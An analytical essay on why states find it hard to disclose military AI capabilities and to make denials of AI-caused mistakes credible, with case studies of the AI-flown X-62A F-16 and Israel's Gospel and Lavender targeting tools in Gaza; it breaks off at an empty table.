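# Why militaries find it hard to publicize AI-enabled capabilities and to correct mistakes during armed conflict

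## What a state needs to say about its military AI, and what stops it

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly aircraft, recognise objects in video, propose targets and sort intelligence. Two months after US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for settling its plans for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). As a government fields more of these systems, it will have to explain them more often to rivals, allies and its own public.

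Most of those explanations come down to three statements. A government describes a capability ("We can do this") to deter a rival or reassure a friend. It denies intent after a weapon has hit something ("We did not mean that"), or it explains what caused a mistake ("This is what went wrong").

A government that announces what its military AI can do helps rivals prepare against it. It therefore faces a conceal-or-reveal choice between hiding a capability to keep its wartime value and showing it to influence a rival. If one of its systems makes a mistake, the government can deny intent, but a deliberate attacker would do the same. Explaining the cause would help support the denial, but with AI software the government may not know what the cause was.

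### The systems in question

An AI-enabled capability is a military function whose performance depends on AI software. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Its software recognises and classifies possible targets in large volumes of battlefield data (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025).

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or actions, while a person formally decides. For example, software might merge satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video into a list of suspected launch sites, and an officer then approves or rejects each one. Ukraine used MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, for the data-gathering part, combining commercial satellite imagery with classified intelligence.

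An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some loitering munitions fit this definition. These small drones circle over an area until their software matches a radar signal to a stored list, then dive on the source. This matching requires no machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025) therefore treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a subset of lethal autonomous weapons. The distinction matters because some of the best-known errors attributed to military AI came from older automation with fixed rules, or mainly from people.

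Officials and scholars do not draw these lines in the same places. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapon" means. The lines may also move. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised text contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future. But a foreign government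 would have trouble comparing the two, because the Pentagon has not released the doctrine.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outward opacity is what other states and the public cannot see of a military's systems, mainly because of secrecy. It can also extend to unclassified documents. The targeting doctrine is unclassified, yet the newest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV.

Militaries have real reasons to withhold details about their AI. Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that details of how a system functions can show an adversary where to poison its data or interfere with its operation. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary infers something sensitive from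 declassified pieces that look harmless one at a time. After an accident, one such piece might be a sensor log that shows the range at which the software classified a ship.

Some nuclear states have disclosed approximate warhead numbers as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. These numbers don't reveal how the warheads work. But with software, the other side often wants to know exactly how it works. This also complicates verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

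Marijan distinguishes "external transparency", openness towards other states and the public, from "internal transparency", a military's understanding of its own systems, and finds governments much more willing to promise internal transparency. Under the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which more than fifty states have endorsed, "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit military AI, but rival states get nothing to inspect.

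### What the state itself cannot see

Even the internal promise is hard to keep, because the state using a system may be unable to see or reconstruct exactly why the system acted as it did. This inward opacity has several sources, only one of which is in the AI model.

The "black box" problem is that a deep neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of numerical operations, without giving a readable chain of reasons. Engineers can fit a simpler surrogate, such as a short decision tree, to the network's outputs and read that instead. But a surrogate is only an approximation, and Marijan cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding". An investigator might learn from it what usually leads the network to label a ship hostile, but still not know why the network applied that label in a particular incident.

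The scholar Nathan Gabriel Wood, whose argument Marijan discusses, holds that a commander needs only to predict when a system will work and when it will fail, much as a soldier can use a radio without being able to build one. That seems right for the person deciding whether to switch the system on, but Marijan replies that after a disaster somebody has to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a human was at fault, and prediction alone will not settle that. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine distinguish a live view of what a system is doing from a later explanation of why it did it, and expect the explanation to be practical mainly when there is enough time. This is a problem for a government that has just sunk a rival's ship, because it needs that explanation within hours.

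Inward opacity also has more mundane sources. The data behind an action may sit in databases that do not connect, with the radar track in one, the register of known ships in another, and the notice of a planned passage in a third. Lawrence reported that US Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained of a similar problem in an October 2026 memo, writing that faulty classification slows innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes".

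Logs may be missing too. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer assessed a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, and no log recorded what they did. The gap was in the network, not in an AI model's reasoning. Anduril, the company leading the work, replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that developers had already addressed the concerns. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that the Army has apparently mitigated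 the problem. The memo is therefore evidence about an early prototype, not the current platform. By August 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), NGC2 brought together more than 40 applications, and the Army was still working to prove that it could secure them as fast as it added them.

A newer Pentagon instruction does require records, but of how software is developed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. These records would help an investigator trace a fault to how a team built the software, but they would not show what a weapon's sensors detected or what each operator did.

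Ownership is another obstacle, because private companies write much of the software and the military may have no right or no practical means to inspect it. The Brennan Center notes that proprietary targeting algorithms are opaque, which makes it hard for the military to check them for hidden biases that lead to civilians being misidentified. The 2025 NGC2 memo also listed as a concern third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment, one of which had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. In June 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that Anduril, partnered with Palantir, would lead the common data layer of NGC2. An Army investigator who wants to know what passed through that layer may well have to ask the contractors. Marijan recommends that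 militaries demand detailed documentation from vendors on development, testing and known limitations, but she warns that vendors can game their own certifications.

Finally, classification keeps information from a state's own people. Lawrence reports that hundreds of US officials have the authority to classify information in the first place, and that the Air Force has acknowledged high error rates and frequent over-classification. Wallin noted that over-classified material may never reach the organisations that need it. For example, a diplomat on the telephone to a rival government might have no clearance for the programme that caused the accident. Feinberg proposes a pilot scheme in which AI tools help manage classification, but Wallin worries that the tools could also misclassify information faster.

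The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for the combination of government secrecy and AI software whose workings people cannot read. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* sets out her argument that overseers will find it harder to check national security decisions, and that even the people making those decisions cannot fully understand how they come about. Her book of the same name, reviewed by Patel (2025), concerns accountability at home, to Congress, the courts and the public. A rival state is in a worse position than any of these to check such decisions; members of Congress can at least receive classified briefings.

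### Two warships sunk by mistake

A hypothetical from the literature on the law of self-defence illustrates the problem. State A keeps a fleet of armed autonomous undersea vehicles on permanent patrol, programmed to fire missiles at the source of an actual or imminent attack. The fleet has passed the military's standard tests. Two warships of State B cross State A's territorial sea in innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through without threatening the coastal state. The software classifies the crossing as an imminent attack, and the vehicles sink both ships. Nobody in State A intended the sinking, and its engineers may never establish why it happened.

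This is an unplanned action, one that no one with authority intended. Several different histories could lie behind it:

- Malfunction: the sensors supplied accurate data and the software still produced the wrong classification. Mishra and colleagues describe how a model can overfit, which means that it fits its training data so closely that it fails on real data with a different statistical pattern.
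- Bad data: the software worked as its designers intended, on false inputs. A register might list the wrong ships. An adversary might have corrupted the training data (data poisoning) or fed the sensors a false signal (spoofing).
- Operator error: someone set the threat threshold too low, or sent the vehicles into waters for which nobody had tested them.
- Unauthorized use: an officer armed the vehicles without orders, or an intruder took control of them.

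The categories overlap somewhat. Poor training data can cause what looks like a malfunction, and so can a commander who ignores the limits in the manual. One version of the hypothetical fits none of the categories well. Two states' undersea fleets meet, and one uses active sonar, which the other jams. The first fleet responds with warning shots, and the second sinks it with missiles. Each fleet acted as its designers had trained it to. If there was an error, it was that neither state had tested its machines against another state's.

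Every one of these histories would look like an attack to State B. It knows that missiles came from State A's vehicles, in waters that State A patrols, and hit two warships, which are the sort of target a planner would choose. The evidence that could distinguish a corrupted register from an order from the capital is in State A's computers and its officers' memories, which State B cannot examine. On one reading of international law, an honest and objectively reasonable mistake could excuse State A, but State A would have to show that it had made one.

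### What a denial is worth

State A now says that its vehicles malfunctioned. How far should State B believe it? Some invented numbers help here. Suppose State B starts out thinking there is a 0.4 probability that State A planned the attack, and so 0.6 that it was an error. When new evidence arrives, State B weighs each possibility by how likely that evidence would be if the possibility were true (this is Bayes' rule):

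P(planned | evidence) = 0.4 × *p* / (0.4 × *p* + 0.6 × *e*)

Here *p* is the chance of seeing the evidence if State A planned the attack, and *e* is the chance of seeing it if State A made an error.

A state that had erred would always claim a malfunction, and a state that had planned the attack would claim one, say, 90% of the time. A bare claim of malfunction therefore hardly changes State B's estimate of the probability that the attack was planned, which falls from 0.40 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.60), or about 0.38.

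State A needs a costly signal, which is a statement or act that others can believe because a deceiver would find it too expensive or difficult to imitate. A detailed technical record might work if its sensor data, software versions and operator commands fit together and hold up under State B's questioning. Suppose a planner could produce a convincing record only 10% of the time. The record's value as evidence then depends on how often an honest state could produce one. The table compares a state that keeps good records and can do so 80% of the time with one that has heavy inward opacity and can do so 20% of the time. Each row starts again from 0.4.

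| What State B receives | Chance if planned | Chance if an error | State B's belief that it was planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of malfunction | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| A record, where erring states usually have one | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| No record, where erring states usually have one | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| A record, where erring states seldom have one | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| No record, where erring states seldom have one | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

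Where good records are common, the record nearly clears State A, and failing to produce one is strong evidence against it. Where they are rare, the same record still leaves State B with a 0.25 probability that State A is guilty, because forgeries make up a larger share of the convincing records State B would expect to see. In that case, State B can also infer almost nothing from a missing record.

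If State A is innocent and has good records, it finds the evidence 80% of the time, and State B's suspicion averages about 0.21. With poor records, the average is about 0.39, almost exactly where State B began. Inward opacity weakens a truthful state's account, even when that state finds the evidence. It helps a guilty State A, which would face an average suspicion of 0.68 if State B expects good records but only 0.41 if State B expects poor ones.

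Withholding a record can do as much damage as not having one. Suppose State A can reconstruct the event 80% of the time, but its generals agree to release the record in only a quarter of those cases. The chance that State B sees a record is again 20%, so the bottom two rows of the table apply.

The model treats the starting figure of 0.4 as given, but in practice it would depend on the history between the two states. If old hostility put State B at 0.8, a record from a state with good archives would lower that only to 0.33, and one from a state with poor archives only to 0.67. The 10% figure for forgery is also a guess, and State B would have to guess too. If a planner could fake a convincing record half the time, the 0.08 in the table would rise to 0.29. The model also leaves out politics. State B's government may accept a poorly supported explanation because it wants to avoid a war, or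 reject a well-supported one because it wants a pretext.

State A could also recall the whole fleet while State B watches. It could do this without knowing the cause, and the signal would be credible because a state planning further attacks would be reluctant to withdraw its fleet. But the recall would leave State A's coast unpatrolled at a very tense moment and show every other rival that the fleet is unreliable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that doubts about reliability could also lead to deliberate escalation if conflict already looks imminent, because leaders who discover that an adversary has compromised one of their AI systems may lose confidence in capabilities they depend on.

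## The AI-flown F-16: a capability shown with its results withheld

A government also needs credibility when nothing has gone wrong and it only wants a rival to know that its AI works. The US Air Force has had this problem with the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 on which it has tested AI pilots since December 2022. These pilots are machine-learning software, so they are AI in the narrow sense. Officials have published a good deal about how the aircraft flew against human pilots, but very little about how often it won.

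### From the simulator to live dogfights

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year training AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in dogfights. The agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat the other seven and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. The organisers streamed the match live on YouTube, and DARPA published the score the following week in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

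The contest's conditions favored the AI agent. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the rules allowed only the nose cannon and that the agent had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, whereas a real pilot has to find his opponent and estimate what he is doing. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the agents had also not yet learned to respect the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials, was frank about the value of such a win, saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020).

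In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the real X-62A over several days, with a safety pilot aboard. They used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, acknowledged in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that some results differed from those in the simulator, but he did not say which.

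The AI-flown X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 over two weeks in September 2023. It started with defensive flying, then attacked, and later met its opponent nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force and DARPA announced the fights on 17 April 2024. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives the number of test flights (21), the number of lines of flight-critical software the team changed (over 100,000) and the safety record. Pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

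Neither that account nor DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) named a winner. When reporters asked two days later, Hefron said the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing", because the purpose was to show that the agents could fly safely. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win–loss ratio for "national security reasons".

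In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a panel that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the remark, which leaves open whether he meant live or simulated fights. On 2 May 2024 he rode in the front seat of the X-62A during a mock dogfight, and the Air Force let two news organisations watch on condition that they reported nothing until it was over. One was the Associated Press, whose article *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Six days after the flight, Kendall told a Washington conference that it had been "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, according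 to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A foreign analyst could conclude from these remarks that the AI won routinely, that some versions of it won, or that it won about half the time.

The 2026 disclosures follow a similar pattern. In February Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. In August the company and the Air Force described April tests in which an agent used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts the April tests with earlier ones, which relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

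Lockheed Martin (2026) reported 27 intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, includes neither that figure nor the number of attempts. But Kohler, who is also the test wing's chief spokesman, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that human operators had locked onto the targets in the 2024 dogfights while the AI flew, and that in April 2026 the AI locked on by itself. Kendall's "even fight" therefore tested the AI's flying but not its ability to lock onto targets.

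### When it pays to reveal

The political scientists Green and Long (2020) offer a theory of such choices in *Conceal or Reveal*, which concerns clandestine capabilities, those that depend on secrecy to work. A method of tracking submarines, for example, may stop working once the enemy learns about it, whereas a new tank still works. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its advantage. But a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, and a rival may dismiss a claim made without evidence as a bluff.

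Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this is too simple for a long peacetime competition, in which a state also wants to impress its rival year after year. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could replace the capability if disclosure ruined it, and when the rival would have trouble producing a countermeasure.

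*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives two Cold War examples of these conditions. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems. The United States kept it secret because it was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, however, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic to expose Moscow's false account. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing procedures across the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow and expensive.

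The X-62A meets the replacement condition fairly well. Green and Long's concern is how much the United States would lose if a rival learned to beat this particular software. In 2024 it would have lost little, because human pilots still flew the Air Force's fighters and several developers had agents that could fly the test aircraft. The X-62A's operators told Copp that no other country had a jet like it, but that is a different kind of uniqueness from the one that matters to Green and Long.

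Disclosure may also help a technology spread, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) took up in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once somebody has demonstrated a frontier AI capability, reproducing it tends to cost less. China could learn from the April 2024 announcement that live AI dogfights were possible, which is valuable to know before paying for a programme.

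How easily a rival could respond depends on which fact the Air Force reveals. A rival that learns software can fly a dogfight has no quick countermeasure; it would have to build its own agents or change how it fights. A table of results by starting position would be easier to exploit. If it showed that the AI kept losing when it began with an opponent behind it, foreign pilots could practise getting behind it. So the theory favours announcing the capability and hiding the detailed results. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, stated a similar rule in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

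This explanation fits the bare win–loss ratio less well. Knowing that the AI won, say, seven fights out of ten would not help a pilot beat it, although it might help Chinese planners judge how urgently to respond. And Kendall gave an approximate result in public less than three weeks after Hefron had declined to. Perhaps the officials at the briefing were following a general rule on combat data. They may also have wanted headlines about safety, or the score may have been disappointing. DARPA published the 5–0 win of 2020 immediately, so a rival who thinks the Pentagon publishes its good scores will take the silence of 2024 as a sign of a mediocre one, unless they also think it classifies every live combat result.

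### What is different about software

Someone photographing the X-62A from outside Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, could not learn whether the AI agent inside was any good, because the aircraft looks the same either way. Older weapons had some of this problem too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak described advanced military systems as "black boxes" in peacetime. But anyone with a suitable radar can at least measure how far a missile flies in a test. With general-purpose AI models, a rival may not even be able to tell what the software is for, because, as Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma*, developers can cheaply adapt civilian models to military use.

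A demonstration helps, but it proves performance only under the conditions tested. The 2020 agent had perfect information, the 2024 agents relied on people to lock onto the target, and the 2026 agent used a real sensor but flew intercepts rather than dogfights. The samples are also small. Kendall saw three versions of the AI in 10 to 12 situations. Even if a single version had fought all 12 and won six, its true chance of winning could plausibly lie anywhere from 21% to 79% (the 95% confidence interval). The 27 intercepts in 2026 seem to be stronger evidence, but an agent that failed one attempt in ten would still complete 27 in a row about 6% of the time, and outsiders don't know whether other attempts failed in between.

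More demonstrations would narrow these ranges, but they would also give a rival something to train against. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's agents learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulated engagements. A rival with enough recordings of an agent's manoeuvres could build an imitation and train its own agents against it for as long as it liked. Even casual remarks can help a rival. After the 2020 final, a Heron engineer explained in a public question-and-answer session that the agent adjusted the controls about ten times a second and could hit opponents in "high aspect" shots, taken when two aircraft approach each other head-on. A pilot who expected to meet that agent would know to avoid head-on passes.

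However, the agent he met might be a different one. Col. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that his team had uploaded software changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and had switched between versions of an agent in the air. The 100,000 lines changed over 21 flights average nearly 5,000 per flight. Such frequent changes make disclosure safer for the Air Force, because a rival who studies last year's agent may be preparing for a version that no longer exists. They also make disclosure less persuasive, because an update can introduce new faults, so a good result from last year doesn't prove that this year's version is good.

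### Which costly signals could carry the claim

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) sorts costly signals into four kinds and applies them to AI. It is mainly about whether a state will keep its promises, whereas "our AI pilot is good" is a claim of fact. A signal supports that claim only if a state with a bad AI pilot would find the signal harder to send than a state with a good one.

A government ties its hands by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. Kendall's flight comes close to this. Copp writes that Kendall went to Edwards partly to make a public statement of confidence, and a crash with the Secretary of the Air Force on board would have been a disaster for the programme. The flight is therefore decent evidence that the AI was safe, although the presence of a safety pilot reduced the risk. It is poor evidence that the AI could win, because a pilot can lose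 every mock fight without endangering his passenger. The Air Force could tie its hands on performance by promising to publish the full results of a named future test, since observers would then take silence as a sign that the AI had done badly.

Sunk costs are those the sender pays at the outset and cannot get back. CSET's example is large investments in testing facilities. The Air Force's plan, as of 2024, for more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft would also require heavy spending of this sort. But spending mostly shows that a government is serious. A government whose AI was still poor might spend even more to try to improve it, and one that had believed an exaggerated sales pitch would spend just as confidently.

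Installment costs are incurred over time, as with continuing verification of an AI system. For an AI pilot, this could mean a yearly series of fights in conditions that outside observers choose, with every result published. A state with a bad agent would keep losing in public, so it would find the signal hard to imitate. Repeating the fights would also account for updates, since each round would test the current version. Of the four kinds of cost, this is the most convincing for performance, but it would also give a rival new training data every year. The Air Force could invite only allied pilots, which might reassure the allies and leave the rival with second-hand accounts. Treaty inspectors face a similar tradeoff between transparency and security.

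Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them later through its own actions. CSET's examples include investing in more interpretable AI models. An Air Force that insisted on agents whose choices engineers could understand might develop them more slowly, then recover the time when it looked for faults or sought approval to fly. The benefit could be considerable. Valpiani said in 2024 that no path existed to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning, and Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* notes that such software's reasoning can be opaque. Interpretability would not show that the agent wins, since an interpretable agent can fly badly. It would be more useful after an accident, when the Air Force had to explain what the agent had done.

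### Advertising and useful doubt

Despite these difficulties, governments and their suppliers constantly advertise their military AI. Lockheed Martin called the April 2026 intercepts a "landmark step". Such claims long predate the current technology. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, the US general William Westmoreland was already describing automated battlefields, with almost instantaneous targeting and firing, in 1969. Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, see a gap between what companies portray and what their systems can do in real operations. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025), they complain that firms sell "ideas, prototypes, and concepts" as if they were finished products. Officials have their own reasons to sound enthusiastic. Kendall, for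 example, told senators about his planned flight at a budget hearing.

Outsiders cannot check claims about these capabilities, so honest claims are hard to prove and exaggeration is easy. Some strategists would add that proof is unnecessary, because doubt alone can deter. Holmes points out that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck and looked invincible, while American ships with better technology kept their missiles out of sight in the hull and looked unimpressive. He thinks China's newer destroyers bring Beijing a similar political benefit, even though foreigners can only guess how well they would fight. He recommends that a state show what it can do and keep the technical data secret. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, goes further and suggests revealing some things so that competitors waste money countering a capability they only partly understand.

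Deception can serve the same end. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding Soviet intelligence false details about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. On this view, withholding the X-62A's score helps the United States, because Chinese planners cannot rule out that the AI beats good pilots and have to prepare for that possibility.

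This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that uncertainty will make a rival more cautious, when it may lead the rival to build faster. There was no indication at the time that China had tested an AI-controlled aircraft outside a simulator, yet the possibility was still a reason for the United States to speed up. The American test pilots told Copp that they would not want to face an adversary's AI-controlled aircraft unless the United States had its own fleet, and Kendall said, "We have to keep running". During a war, governments face further pressures on what they disclose, as Israel did with its targeting software in Gaza.

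Publicizing an AI capability may also make a later claim of malfunction harder to believe. Ron Fehlen, a vice president at Lockheed Martin, said the April 2026 tests showed that the company's AI could "reliably" turn sensor data into action aboard a combat aircraft. If a later version of that software brought down a foreign jet by mistake, the Air Force would want the other government to believe that the software had malfunctioned, but that government could cite Fehlen's statement as a reason to doubt it.

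## Israel's targeting software in Gaza: disclosure and denial during a war

Before the war in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) promoted its targeting software much as Lockheed Martin promoted its AI pilot. Six months into the war, the IDF insisted that one of its best-known tools was "simply a database". By then, Israeli intelligence officers had told journalists that the army relied on the software to choose people and homes to bomb, with very little checking.

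The dispute concerns two tools. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to the officers, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both are decision-support systems, because a person formally approves each target. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Lavender uses machine learning and thinks the Gospel probably does too, although it found less information about the latter.

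### Publicity about speed

The IDF's publicity was mostly about speed. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) describes Momentum, an IDF reform programme that aimed to cut the time between detecting a target and destroying it to "within seconds". In a 2023 Ynetnews interview (*IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*), the recently retired chief of staff Aviv Kochavi called an AI-powered targeting directorate a "machine". He said it produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, half of which the IDF attacked. In earlier years the IDF had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza.

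That spring the IDF let a reporter into its target-bank headquarters. The Jerusalem Post's *A new kind of 'bank'* (2023) reported that the unit approved about 100 targets every 10 days, up from 10 before 2019, and could "incriminate" a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. Kochavi's rate is ten times the newspaper's. Perhaps he was describing days of combat and the newspaper was describing an ordinary week, but neither account defines what counts as one target. The newspaper acknowledged that the changes could lead to more errors, and added only that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

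The publicity continued after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war began. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) reported that in early November a senior intelligence official credited the target bank's work with strikes on more than 11,000 targets. The official would not say how the unit had changed its tactics against tunnels. Announcing the results while hiding the method is a familiar answer to the conceal-or-reveal choice. Brumfiel's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by 14 December, which is more than 300 a day.

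### What the officers said

In November 2023 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Gospel had helped make the bombing so destructive by generating more targets than ever before. He cited seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials, one of whom spoke of a "mass assassination factory", according to Common Dreams. In the extract published by Longreads (2023), another source said that "nothing happens by accident" and that the army knew how many civilians were in each home. This source was alleging that commanders had knowingly accepted civilian deaths, not that the software had made an error.

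*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the second investigation, appeared on 3 April 2024 and drew on accounts from six intelligence officers. UPI (2024) reported that the Lavender software had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. One source quoted in Longreads (2024) said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. According to Ynetnews, the sources said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a sample check found it about 90% accurate.

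The six officers can describe only what they saw, and their units may not have been typical. Abraham told a panel at a journalism festival in Perugia that he phones people and some agree to talk, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Those who agree may be unhappier about the war than those who refuse. But the officers had used the system or watched it being used, which no outside critic of their account had done.

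### What the IDF denied

After The Guardian and +972 published the claims about Lavender, the IDF denied them in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that Lavender cross-references intelligence sources and is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must check each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

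A longer account, IDF (2024), sets out the procedure. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine. The analyst reviews the basis for the suggestion and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer approves that decision, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither a Gospel suggestion nor a person's presence in Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

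Most of the IDF's denial could be true even if the officers were also telling the truth, because the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing what people did under pressure to produce targets. An officer who approves a suspect after 20 seconds is treating a list of suspects as a list of confirmed operatives, even if the rules distinguish the two. The IDF also denies that the tools select targets autonomously, but the Lavender investigation did not claim that they do. Its sources described a human approving each name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

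The two accounts do conflict over prediction. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool starts from people the army already suspects of belonging to a militant group, identifies what they have in common in the surveillance data, and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Either way, the denial sent to The Guardian covered any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

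The IDF might answer that it had stopped using the tool by 2024, or that ranking people for an analyst's attention differs from predicting who is a terrorist. The second answer seems strained. The longer account, with an update dated October 2026, does not repeat the denial about prediction.

### Which claims an outsider could test

Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, warned against "jumping to conclusions" because the Israeli military had not given anyone independent access to its system. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad rules set by people, not a malfunctioning machine. His warning is sound, but it also applies to his own claim about the cause, since he had no access either.

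*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, doubted that the Gospel worked almost by itself, because commanders would want several people to cross-check each target, which would use up much of the time the software saved. The same author's later RUSI article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concedes that the Lavender reports challenged many earlier assumptions. It finds that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

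The table lists the main claims. For example, the IDF told The Washington Post, in a report that NZ Herald republished, that the tools have "minimised collateral damage".

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
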